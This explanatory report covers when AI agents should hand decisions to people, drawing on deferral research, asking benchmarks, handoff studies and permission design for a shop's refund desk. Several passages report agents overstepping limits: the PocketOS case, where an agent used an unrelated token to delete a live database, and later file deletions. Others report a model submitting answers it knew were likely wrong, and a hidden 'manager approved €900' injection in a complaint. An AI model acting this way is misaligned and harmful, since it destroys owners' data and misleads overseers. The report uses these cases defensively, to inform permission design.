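A wrong decision by an agent may do more harm than the same decision by a clerk, perhaps because people take longer to notice it or because customers resent it more. Raghu and colleagues allow for this by multiplying the machine's errors by a weight, λ, so the triage score becomes *f* − λ*g*.

If an agent's error costs three times as much as a clerk's, the score for routine claims changes from 2 − 1 = +1 to 2 − 3 = −1, and those claims go back to people. The agent's seven errors would cost as much as 21 clerk errors, and clerks would make only 14. The decision changes when an agent's error costs more than twice as much as a clerk's (λ > 2). A manager who knows both error rates exactly can therefore still divide the claims wrongly by misjudging the relative cost of errors.

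A high weight doesn't always rule out automation. In the eye study, the simple uncertainty measure picked out 35% of the images on which the algorithm made no errors, and the trained networks picked out 44%. When there are no errors, the weight makes no difference. An error-free set doesn't prove that the next image is safe, but a very low error rate is often enough. Suppose the shop finds that 400 of its 700 routine claims have a clear photograph and a courier's note confirming the damage, and that the agent gets only one such claim in 1,000 wrong. With a weight of 3, their score is 2 − 0.3 = +1.7, so the agent should keep them and only the other 300 should go back to clerks.

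### Learning to defer

So far, a manager has sorted claims by category. A system can instead learn from past cases when to answer and when to pass a case to a person, which is called learning to defer. Older systems could also decline to answer, but the penalty for declining was fixed, no matter who took over. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing learning to defer in 2018, by making the penalty depend on the human expert's decisions.

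*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes the standard version of learning to defer. A classifier chooses an answer, and a second component, the rejector, decides whether to use that answer or ask the expert. The system incurs a loss of 1 whenever the final answer is wrong. The best possible rejector asks the expert when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier.

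This differs from passing on every case where the agent is unsure. If the agent is 60% likely to be right about a blurred photograph and a clerk only 55%, the agent should decide, although it is unsure. If the agent is 85% likely to be right about a suspicious claim and a clerk 90%, the clerk should decide, although the agent is fairly confident. Whether an agent can recognise its own doubtful cases and ask for help is a separate question.

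The usual methods for training such a system can't directly minimize the number of wrong decisions, because they need a quantity that changes smoothly and this number changes in jumps. Developers instead train the system to score each possible answer, and they add "pass it on" to the list. The refund system would then choose between paying, refusing and passing the claim to a clerk. For each past claim, training raises the score of the correct answer, and also the score of passing it on if the clerk got that claim right. The trained system picks the option with the highest score. The shop would need past claims for which it knows both the correct outcome and the clerk's decision, but many shops record only the clerk's decision.

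A shop that rents its model usually can't retrain it like this. But it can leave the agent as it is and train a separate program to sort the claims. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) call this arrangement "two-stage" in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*.

*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) sets out rules for a different goal, which is to automate as much work as possible while keeping the error rate among the released answers under a limit. With a limit of 2%, the refund agent could decide all 700 routine claims and 116 of the disputes, because its average error rate over those 816 claims would be just under 2%. Such a limit is easy to state to a customer or a regulator. But clerks would make half as many errors on those 116 disputes, so a shop that automates up to the limit will make about 30 errors a day instead of 25.

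### Cases that look alike

The best division of the 1,000 claims gives an expected total of 25 errors only if the shop can recognise all three kinds of claim on arrival. If 20 of the 100 fraudulent claims look routine, they go to the agent, which makes 6 errors on them where clerks would have made 2. The expected total then rises to 29.

The shop can't fix this by sorting more carefully with the same information, because all 720 claims look routine and it has to treat them alike. The agent should still handle the whole group, since it would make 13 errors and clerks would make 16. If more than 35 fraudulent claims were hidden among the routine ones, the whole group should go to clerks. A new piece of information, such as the customer's history of claims, would help, and it is worth paying for if it costs less than the four errors a day it could prevent.

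*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies how to design a machine when a person chooses which decisions to hand over to it. In the paper's model, the person and the machine have different facts about each case, and neither can distinguish between cases that differ only in facts they don't have. For example, if users never let a flight-booking agent book business trips, because those depend on company rules it doesn't have access to, its designer should stop training it on business trips and improve it for holidays.

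Designing a machine only for the cases it will handle can make the person and machine more accurate together. Take a grid of 16 equally likely cases, where the person can tell which of four rows a case is in and the machine can tell which of four columns. The right action is a number, and the loss is the squared distance from it. In one row the right number is always 40, so the person can handle that row perfectly. A machine designed for all 16 cases picks the average of each column, and the 40s make its choices too high for the other rows. If the designer ignores that row, the average loss of person and machine together falls from 54.5 to 5.3, even though the machine's average loss on its own rises from 202 to about 268. A shop that buys the agent with the best overall score could therefore get worse results when people handle some of the cases.

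Finding the best design is hard because the designer has to choose which of the person's categories the machine should serve, and the number of combinations doubles with each extra category. Greenwood and colleagues proved that no efficient method works for every version of the problem unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Efficient methods exist for some simpler versions, including those where the person or the machine has only a few facts that the other lacks. A designer can also build a general machine, see where people use it, rebuild it for those cases and repeat. This sometimes settles on a poor design, but in Greenwood and colleagues' simulations it often came close to the best.

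### Queues

Every claim the agent passes to an expert also delays the claims behind it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) recommends deferring a case only if the expected cost of the model's error exceeds the marginal cost of deferral. That marginal cost includes the expert's time and the added wait for later cases. It rises as the queue grows, so the system should accept less reliable answers from the model when the experts are busy.

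Suppose a wrong refund decision costs the shop €50. Passing a disputed claim to a clerk lowers the chance of error by 4 percentage points, which saves €2 on average, and passing on a suspected fraud saves €10. On a quiet morning, when one more claim in the queue costs €1 in work and delay, clerks should get both kinds of claim. When a courier's lorry overturns and claims pile up, that cost may be €5, and clerks should get only the suspected frauds. If the queue stayed that long all day, the shop would expect 33 errors, the same number as if clerks had time for only 100 claims. A fixed rule that sends every disputed claim to a person would prevent some of those errors but make customers wait longer than the shop thinks worthwhile.

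In their experiments, Saketos and colleagues set a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for each round of waiting. The experts had a 35% chance of finishing a case in each round. By their formula, sending an answer to an expert is never worthwhile if it is more than about 69% likely to be right, even when no other cases are waiting.

The system must also estimate how accurate the model is, using only cases that experts have reviewed, and those reviews often arrive after a delay. An agent that gets 30% of fraud claims wrong has about a one-in-six chance of getting its first five right. A system that relied on those five results might stop sending fraud claims to experts, and would then never get the evidence to correct its estimate. Saketos and colleagues therefore use a deliberately low estimate of accuracy until enough reviews have come back. In simulations with three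 sets of questions and two language models, a variant of this method came closer to the ideal policy than every other method in the main comparison.

They assume that experts are always right, which makes passing a case to them look more useful than it would be with real clerks. Their model also leaves out some feedback that a refund desk gets from customers, who complain about wrong refusals but rarely report a refund they shouldn't have received.

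### Where the formula stops

The formula assigns each case entirely to the machine or entirely to people, and counts one error at the end. Greenwood and colleagues likewise study a single decision, which they describe as arguably the simplest setting for an agent. But a refund claim takes several steps. If the agent summarizes the message and a clerk decides the dispute from that summary, a misreading by the agent can cause the clerk to make an error, so *f* and *g* are no longer separate. The formula also omits the work of handing over a claim and the awkwardness of discovering fraud after the agent has promised the money.

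The mix of cases can also change. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) compares policies on a fixed mix of cases, and its analysis would need a different model to cover changes in experts' behaviour or availability. At a refund desk, the division itself may change the mix. Fraudsters who notice that plain, polite claims get paid within a minute will start writing theirs that way. If the number of hidden frauds rises from 20 to 60, the same division produces 37 errors a day, which is worse than having no agent.

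People's accuracy also changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading breast scans correctly cleared 82.74% of healthy patients in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. The system Mou and colleagues built tracks an expert's recent results and sends the expert fewer cases when accuracy drops. They tested it mainly on simulated experts. When they replayed three people's real image labels, accuracy was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points higher than with ordinary learning to defer, though the smallest gain could be chance.

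Zhang and colleagues also model how each case a person reviews affects their later accuracy, which first rises with practice and then falls with fatigue. In their model, sending someone a mildly doubtful claim at ten o'clock can cause an error on a serious one at four. This is plausible, but their fatigue curves are simulated too.

The kinds of cases people receive can affect them as much as the number. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, had 226 people sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. People who saw equal numbers of each classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly, compared with 62% for people whose images were 90% smooth galaxies. People also did worse on galaxies that were not smooth when those were the majority. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that a long run of identical answers made people doubt themselves and switch. Similarly,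 a clerk who has refused 30 claims in a row may start to wonder whether the next one is honest. However, the participants were not experts, received no feedback and did not know the mix in advance, so clerks who know what is in their pile may be less affected.

A fairly small decline in the clerks' accuracy would cancel the benefit of dividing the claims. If clerks who see only disputes and fraud get 7.5% of disputes wrong instead of 4%, the shop makes 7 + 15 + 10 = 32 errors, as many as the clerks made before it had an agent. The triage score would still send every dispute to a clerk, because 7.5% is less than the agent's 8%.

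## Does an agent know when to ask a person?

The triage score is based on what the shop knows when a claim arrives, but some difficulties appear only after work has begun. Suppose a customer reports a broken vase and attaches a clear photograph, so the shop gives the claim to the agent. Partway through, the agent finds that the order contained two vases at different prices, and that the shop's Christmas email promised 60 days for returns although the written policy allows 30. The agent has to notice that it needs a fact it can't look up, and ask a person instead of guessing.

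### A test with missing facts

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests this skill with 300 tasks taken from existing benchmarks. Half require changes to software and half a database query in SQL. Annotators hid three to five "blockers" in each task, which are gaps that prevent a correct result until somebody fills them. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing facts, such as a question about "quick" pit stops that gives no time limit. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as one about countries in the Middle East, and 22% are contradictions, such as a question about northern California that names schools in the south. Reviewers rejected any blocker that an agent could resolve by guessing or searching.

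In HiL-Bench, the agent can send questions to a function called ask_human, which a language model answers instead of a person. The model compares each question with the list of blockers, returns the stored answer if the question targets one of them, and otherwise returns "irrelevant question". The benchmark measures whether agents ask well, but it doesn't cover handing over a task, because the agent keeps the task throughout.

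An agent that asks all its questions at the start would miss most of the gaps, because they become visible only during the work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read an SQL task and ask questions but could not inspect the database, it found 11% of the gaps. With access to the database, it found 61%.

The benchmark scores the questions with a measure called Ask-F1, which combines two shares:

- Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker.
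- Recall is the share of the blockers that the agent asks about.

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a refund claim has four gaps and an agent asks three questions, two of which each address a different gap. Its precision is about 67%, its recall is 50%, and its Ask-F1 is about 57%. Another agent asks 50 questions, four of which cover the four gaps. Its recall is 100% but its precision is only 8%, so its Ask-F1 is about 15%. An ordinary average would give the two agents similar scores, 58% and 54%, even though the second wastes much more of the clerk's time. But the first agent would probably still get the refund wrong, because two gaps remain open. In HiL-Bench, an agent has to resolve every blocker to solve a task.

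The table gives the results in the paper. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | SQL solved, full information | SQL solved, agent must ask | SQL Ask-F1 | Software solved, full information | Software solved, agent must ask | Software Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
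| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |

The models could do the work when they had the facts, so most of the drop comes from not getting them. Even an agent that asks fairly well can fall short when a task has several blockers. If it has a 61% chance of finding each of four blockers, and the chances are independent, it finds all four in only about 14% of attempts.

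These results are already out of date. On Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the best score in December 2026 was about 80%, by Muse Wonder 1.0, and Claude Fable 5.2 had 77%. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38% there but 24% in the paper for both kinds of task together, so the two sets of results aren't strictly comparable. But on the leaderboard itself, the best score is about twice that of Opus 4.6. The best current agents evidently ask for most of what they need on this test. However, the leaderboard appears to allow three attempts, while an agent at a refund desk usually gets one.

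### Three ways of failing to ask

Trinh and colleagues used another model to classify more than 3,600 failures, and found a different pattern in each family of models. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs without noticing that they lacked information. For example, GPT-5.4 had to find badges for mentorship but searched for any badge. The two GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task on average, although the average task contained nearly four blockers.

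Claude Opus 4.6 was better at detecting that something was missing but often did nothing about it. In 8 of 20 SQL failures that involved a wrong goal or invented information, it had clear evidence that its answer was wrong and submitted it anyway, though it could have asked. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked an average of 6.6 broad questions per SQL task, and only 36% of them targeted a blocker.

Newer models may fail differently, but the distinction is useful to a shop. If an agent writes that it is stuck and then refuses a refund, the harness can detect that statement and stop the refusal. This check doesn't work when the agent gives no sign of doubt.

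Asking also improves with training. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a blocker and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of a task, the model also received a reward equal to the share of blockers it had found. On 30 new tasks of each kind, precision, recall and the share of tasks solved all rose. Training on SQL alone also improved asking on software tasks, and vice versa. This suggests the model learned something general about gaps, though each test had only 30 tasks.

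The rewards also determine how readily an agent should interrupt people. In a task with four blockers, finding a new one earns 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, so a question is worth asking if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding one. A shop with busy clerks might want a larger penalty for questions that find nothing new, particularly if constant questions lead the clerks to answer without reading.

### Can uncertainty trigger the question?

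The harness can measure the model's uncertainty and intervene when it is high, instead of relying on the agent to ask. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) tested this without involving a person, using a small, cheap model that hands single decisions to a larger model.

The small model proposes an action as a short text of *L* tokens. If it gave the *i*th token a probability *p*ᵢ, its uncertainty is

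*U* = −(1/*L*) Σ log *p*ᵢ.

A two-token action has an uncertainty of about 0.40 if the tokens' probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5, and about 0.01 if both are 0.99. If the uncertainty, *U*, exceeds a threshold, the larger model decides that step. To set the threshold, the group ran the small model on 100 practice episodes and chose a value at which the larger model would decide about five steps per episode. A shop could set its threshold the same way, based on how many questions its clerks can answer in a day.

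On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores, the small model Qwen3-80B succeeded in 68% of episodes. When it could hand steps over to the larger Qwen3-480B, it succeeded in 79%, the same as the larger model alone, and the test cost $15.39 instead of $52.44. The larger model handled only about 15% of the steps. But handing over steps at random raised the success rate to 76%, so most of the gain didn't depend on which steps the larger model took.

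The uncertainty signal was only moderately informative. When another model labelled 2,411 steps as right or wrong, the wrong step had higher uncertainty than the right one in about 68% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Uncertainty about the model's reasoning, rather than its chosen action, did worse, at 62%. On ALFWorld, the measure tended to trigger late in an episode, after the small model had already gone far in the wrong direction. It probably can't detect the GPT models' pattern of failure, because an agent that wrongly assumes a 30-day limit may confidently refuse the refund.

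Asking the agent how confident it is has a similar weakness. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, which presents findings from the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, distinguishes calibration from discrimination. Discrimination is an agent's ability to tell the tasks it will solve from those it won't. An agent that reports 90% confidence on every claim and gets 90% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its reports can't help anyone choose which claims to check. Recent models have become better calibrated, but their discrimination has improved on some benchmarks and worsened on others.

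Even a correct judgement may not lead to the right action. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, asked models which tools they would need for each of 1,076 tasks, then watched which tools they used. The test covers only the choice between a model's own abilities and outside tools, not handing a task to a person or a stronger model. On tasks that needed no tool, GPT-5 correctly judged that it needed none 94% of the time but refrained from using one only 59% of the time. GPT-5.5 did worse at both, with 68% and 33%. Calling an unnecessary tool is a milder error than failing to ask a clerk, but a shop could be similarly misled if it only asks its agent when it would consult one.

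### Continuing somebody else's work

When the agent or the harness escalates, a person or another model has to take over unfinished work. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of handing work from one model to another. They paired a weaker and a stronger model from each of two families, Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. On 500 software repairs, they switched models at seven points in the first half of a typical run and varied what the second model received. The first model's file changes stayed in place unless the stronger model started over. The study took 58,000 runs.

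| What happened | Claude: solved | Claude: cost per task | GPT: solved | GPT: cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 60.7% | $0.40 | 58.7% | $0.06 |
| Stronger model alone | 79.2% | $0.72 | 83.7% | $0.47 |
| Stronger continues with the full record | 69.2% | $1.61 | 67.5% | $0.36 |
| Stronger continues with the weaker model's summary | 71.8% | $0.75 | 68.8% | $0.27 |
| Stronger continues with the changed files only | 72.4% | $0.81 | 79.7% | $0.50 |
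| Stronger starts again from nothing | 79.2% | $0.90 | 83.7% | $0.51 |

With the full record, the stronger model recovered only 47% of the quality gap for Claude and 36% for GPT. For Claude, discarding the first model's work and starting again would have been cheaper and more accurate, although Ganz and colleagues used separate runs to calculate the figures for starting again. The cost is high partly because the expensive model has to process the long record at each step.

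The stronger model did better without the weaker model's record, perhaps because it no longer repeated that model's mistakes. But a model given the full record wasn't told that another model had written it, while the others were told that a previous agent had worked on the task. Some of the improvement may come from that notice.

When a stronger model worked first and a weaker one finished, removing the record reduced the share of the quality gap that the pair recovered from 50% to 28% for Claude and from 79% to 53% for GPT. The kind of task also changes the result. When requirements arrived over several messages, Claude's stronger model recovered 86% of the gap even with the full record. A refund dispute may be closer to this case, since customers often supply the important facts late.

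Other experiments show more clearly which parts of a record are worth keeping. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a coding agent at 181 points and had successor models of similar size continue the work. Successors given a full log or a short note took 20% to 59% fewer steps at the median than those given only the files. The effect on the number of tasks solved was smaller and less consistent. KC and Budathoki's structured note listed what had changed, what the tests showed, what remained uncertain, what to verify and what might need undoing. They also told the successors to treat the note as evidence to check.

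*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) compared a structured record of decisions and finished actions with the latest part of the transcript, cut to the same length. Across 739 tasks, all six receiving models met every requirement more often with the structured record. GPT-5.4 did so on 52.1% of tasks with the record, compared with 44.7% with the partial transcript and 57.9% with the full history. A successor therefore seems to benefit from knowing what has been decided and done, while a weaker model's reasoning may hinder it.

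### When a person takes over

All of these handovers were from one model to another, and handing over to a clerk would have different drawbacks. A model can read a long record in seconds, but a clerk may need ten minutes while the customer waits. Starting again is also less attractive if the customer has to repeat the whole story. A clerk might adopt an agent's misreading of a photograph, much as the stronger models may have followed earlier mistakes, but these experiments didn't test whether people do this.

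More direct evidence comes from a field experiment at Alibaba in August 2024, which Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. It involved 647 customer service workers, 302 of whom supervised an agent that handled standard enquiries. A monitoring program could call the worker in, or the worker could take over unprompted. The agent itself did not decide when to escalate. The researchers compared 11,069 of its chats with similar chats that people handled from start to finish:

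| How the chat went | Share of chats | Length | Customer contacted the company again | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program detected a problem beyond the agent's ability | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Program detected a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Worker chose to take over | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
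| Nobody took over | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |

Workers could rescue a chat when the agent had reached the limit of its abilities, though it took longer. They did much worse once the customer was angry. They took over later in these chats, and then sent fewer messages, looked for less information and offered fewer solutions. The researchers suspect that workers put in less effort when a chat seems beyond repair.

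Timing is a plausible explanation, but the experiment randomized only which workers were assigned to the agent, not when they took over a chat. Angry customers might have given low ratings however early a person took over, and the comparison with other chats could not account for anger that developed during the conversation. The agent is also more than two years old, so the share of chats that needed a person is probably out of date. The workers' loss of effort is harder to dismiss because it concerns people, not the model.

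It is less certain what a person needs from the handover. Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026) note in *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* that hospitals saw fewer medical errors after introducing standard formats for handing over patients. In their own experiment on 13 half-finished tasks, combining the computer's logs with the outgoing worker's account preserved more useful information than either source alone. A language model that simply summarised both sources kept about as much useful information as a system that first matched the facts, marked conflicts and recorded where each fact came from, but it added considerably more false statements. Nobody continued the tasks from these reports, so the benefit to a successor is only an estimate.

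### What to hand over, and when

For the claim about the vase, a reasonable handover would contain:

- the decision the clerk has to make, such as which vase broke or whether the 60-day promise applies
- the customer's own messages and photographs
- any payments, promises and other completed actions, which code copies from the logs
- the facts that are missing or in conflict, with the source of each conflicting statement
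- what the agent has already tried, and its tentative conclusion, labelled as the agent's own

The clerk should be able to start from the first item without reading the whole conversation, but should have the full record available in case something looks wrong. Putting the agent's conclusion last may help the clerk form an independent view, though nobody in these studies tested the order.

Code should trigger the escalation whenever it can detect the reason for it. Besides a missing delivery date, it can detect that two records give different prices, that the same lookup has failed three times, or that the customer has asked for a person. It can also count messages and call a clerk after three without progress, instead of waiting until the customer is furious. The agent's judgement is still needed for gaps that nobody listed in advance, such as a promise in a Christmas email. The agent should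 therefore be able to add escalations but not cancel those the code triggers.

To test the agent with HiL-Bench's method, the shop can take 50 finished claims, remove from each a fact that decided the outcome, and count how often the agent asks for it. If the agent repeatedly fails to ask for the same kind of fact, and software can detect when that kind is missing, the shop should write a rule that checks for it.

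## When should a capable agent still not be allowed to act?

An agent that usually asks for help will sometimes act without asking, and the harm that follows depends on what it can do at that moment. If an agent working for a shop drafts a bad letter, a clerk can throw it away, but an agent that can delete the shop's order records could close the shop with one confident mistake. The shop therefore has to decide what the agent is allowed to do separately from judging how well it works.

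### Two losses with the same average

The expected loss from an action is the chance that it goes wrong multiplied by the cost if it does. A 0.1% chance of losing €100,000 and a 10% chance of losing €1,000 both have an expected loss of €100. A shop that looked only at expected loss would treat the two actions the same.

Suppose the agent takes each action 1,000 times a year and its mistakes are independent. Each action will then lose the shop an average of €100,000 a year. The €1,000 losses will happen about 100 times, and their total will nearly always fall between €80,000 and €120,000, so the shop can budget for them. The €100,000 loss has a 37% chance of not happening that year, a 37% chance of happening once and a 26% chance of happening at least twice. A shop with €150,000 in the bank will almost certainly survive the small losses, but two large ones would bankrupt it.

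Testing doesn't remove this problem. By the 3/*n* rule, the shop would have to watch 3,000 runs without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 0.1%. It would presumably run those tests on a copy of its records, so it could miss the mistake of confusing the copy with the original.

Being able to undo the action often helps more than a better agent. Let *p* be the chance that the action is wrong, *L* the full loss, *r* the chance that somebody notices and reverses it in time, and *c* the cost of reversing it. Then

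expected loss = *p* × [ *r* × *c* + (1 − *r*) × *L* ].

If the shop can recover deleted records for 48 hours, has a 95% chance of noticing the deletion in time and spends €500 on the recovery, the expected loss falls from €100 to about €5.50. To get the same result by improving the agent, the shop would have to cut the error rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 18,000, and it would need about 55,000 runs without an error to confirm the improvement.

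### Criticality, verifiability and reversibility

In their *Intelligent AI Delegation* framework, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a task by eleven characteristics: complexity, criticality, uncertainty, duration, cost, resource requirements, constraints, verifiability, reversibility, contextuality (how much background and sensitive information the task needs) and subjectivity. These three bear most directly on permission:

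- Criticality is how important the task is and how severe the consequences of failure are.
- Verifiability is how difficult and expensive it is to check the result.
- Reversibility is how far anyone can undo the effects.

Criticality corresponds roughly to *L* in the formula. Reversibility affects *r* and *c*. Verifiability matters twice, because a check can stop a wrong action beforehand or reveal it while there is still time to undo it. At the refund desk, a shop might apply them like this:

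| Action | Harm if wrong | Can the shop check it first? | Can the shop undo it? | Possible permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a letter | None until somebody sends it | Yes | Yes | Agent acts freely |
| Approve a €40 refund | Small | Partly | Sometimes | Agent acts, within a daily limit |
| Approve a €2,000 refund | Larger | Partly | Sometimes | Clerk approves |
| Bar a customer for fraud | Shop may lose an honest customer | With difficulty | Yes, but the customer may not come back | Agent suspends the account for a day; a person decides |
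| Delete order records | Could close the shop | Yes | Only from a separate backup | Agent has no access |

None of the columns covers the agent's skill. Even an agent that could delete records flawlessly should not be allowed to, because no refund requires deleting a record.

Under the framework, an agent can hold standing permissions for routine work that is easy to reverse. For high-stakes work, it gets access only when needed and only for as long as the task lasts, with a person's approval where appropriate. If it passes part of the job to another agent, it passes on only the access that part requires. The system can automatically reassign a failed task if it can be undone, but if the failed task is critical and irreversible, the system must stop or call a person.

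Tomašev and colleagues add a rule, which they call contract-first decomposition, that nobody should delegate a task until there is a precise way to verify the result. If the result is too subjective, expensive or complicated to check, the system keeps splitting the task until each piece can be checked. "Resolve this dispute" fails the test, but the shop can split off finding the order, extracting the date of the complaint and confirming that the photographs are in the file, all of which code can check.

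Splitting the remaining task, the judgement about the photograph, doesn't make it checkable in the same way. One could break it into questions such as "is there a crack?" and "is the packaging crushed?", but correct answers to all of them wouldn't guarantee a correct decision. The rule is useful for separating the checkable parts from the rest. Under the framework, tasks that are hard to verify go to a highly trusted performer or are put under expensive supervision, so somebody still has to decide whom to trust.

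The framework is a proposal, and nobody has shown that it reduces losses. Some evidence supports individual parts of it. For example, Alibaba's success in blocking dangerous memory copies supports enforcing a limit on a critical action, but it doesn't show that eleven characteristics are better than three, or that organisations can score them consistently.

*Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (Gao and Huang, 2026) used four small language models to score 2,087 work activities separately for what AI can do and for the harm a failure could cause. In its formula, a risk of serious litigation caps an activity's automation score at 0.3, whatever the AI's ability, and a risk of injury or death reduces the score to zero. Then 31 experts rated a sample of 100 activities. Their ratings of technical feasibility correlated strongly with the models' (0.88, where 1 is the maximum), but their ratings of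 risk correlated much less (0.53 for managers and 0.57 for technologists). Managers saw more risk than the models did in the ambiguous activities. In interviews, managers described litigation and death as different in kind from ordinary business losses, not just larger. These findings are evidence of how managers think about what AI should be allowed to do. But the study assumed both the 0.3 cap and the reduction to zero, so its results can't show that either is set at the right level.

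### Telling an agent not to, and making it unable to

A rule in the prompt, such as a €100 limit on refunds, is only an instruction. The agent's permission consists of the requests the payment service will accept from it, regardless of why the agent makes them.

The difference is greatest when somebody is trying to mislead the agent. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its valid access. For example, a customer could hide a sentence in a complaint telling the agent that the manager has approved €900. The model might follow that sentence instead of the instruction in its prompt, since it reads both as text, but a payment service that rejects sums that large would still block the payment.

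Permissions have to limit the total harm, though. A limit of €100 per refund doesn't stop an agent from paying 1,000 wrong refunds of €100 in a morning, which is the same €100,000 loss. The shop also needs a limit on the daily total, which caps each day's loss even if nobody has correctly estimated the agent's error rate.

It is also easy to misjudge an agent's permissions. An agent that can run commands and read files on somebody's computer can use any password or access key it finds there, so the list of tools in its harness doesn't cover everything it can do.

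### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had been doing a routine job in a staging environment, a separate version of the system where developers try out changes.

The company's founder, Crane, gives the fullest account from its side in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. Deleting the volume required an API token, a string of characters that authorizes one program to send commands to another. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains,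 but Railway also accepted it for deleting volumes. In nine seconds, one command deleted the live data and the backups stored with it.

The next day, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped the companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. According to *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026), the outage lasted more than 30 hours. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Railway had separate disaster backups and told Crane on Monday that it had recovered the data. The deletion turned out to be reversible, but nobody at PocketOS knew that for most of the weekend.

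Crane writes that the agent had instructions to avoid such actions, both in Cursor's built-in rules and in his project's own rules, and concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing". The rule that the agent quoted afterwards was narrower. It prohibited destructive commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code. Written rules tend to cover only the accidents their authors had in mind, and this one, read literally, may not have covered deleting a storage volume.

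The token wasn't limited enough, and the two companies disagree about whether it could have been. Crane says that all of Railway's tokens had full permissions. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that tokens could be restricted to one workspace, project or even environment, but concedes that this choice wasn't obvious when creating a token. They may disagree less than they appear to, because the restrictions Abdelwahab describes mostly limit where a token works, while Crane wanted to limit which operations it allows. A token restricted to staging would have prevented this deletion. But a token for managing the live site's domains has to work on the live site, and might still have been able to delete the data there.

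Railway also had no delay on deletions made by programs. Its dashboard, which people use, already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours so that anyone could undo a mistake, but the interface for programs deleted them immediately. Abdelwahab explains that this interface had served scripts written to do a particular thing. The agent used the same interface but made the sort of mistake that the dashboard's delay protected people from. Railway has since given both routes the same 48-hour delay. The delay was probably the more dependable of the two missing limits, because it works no matter which token somebody left in a file.

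A more capable model might have made the same mistake. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of what went wrong because, as Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions, a model generates such a confession as it generates any other text. Later incidents are more informative. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July a newer model, Claude Opus 5, mistook a live database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. In September, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Neither case gives an error rate, and newer models may well make this mistake far less often per command, but they evidently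 still make it, and agents now run a great many commands.

### Who pays when the agent is wrong

An agent that can only answer questions can still cost its owner money. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered such a case in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, a chatbot on the airline's website told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the lower bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot's answer linked to, didn't allow applications after the trip, and Air Canada refused the refund.

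The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal called this a "remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The airline had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply easily to a refund agent. A shop that lets an agent write to customers unsupervised should count the cost of false promises among the losses the agent can cause, even if the agent can't issue payments.

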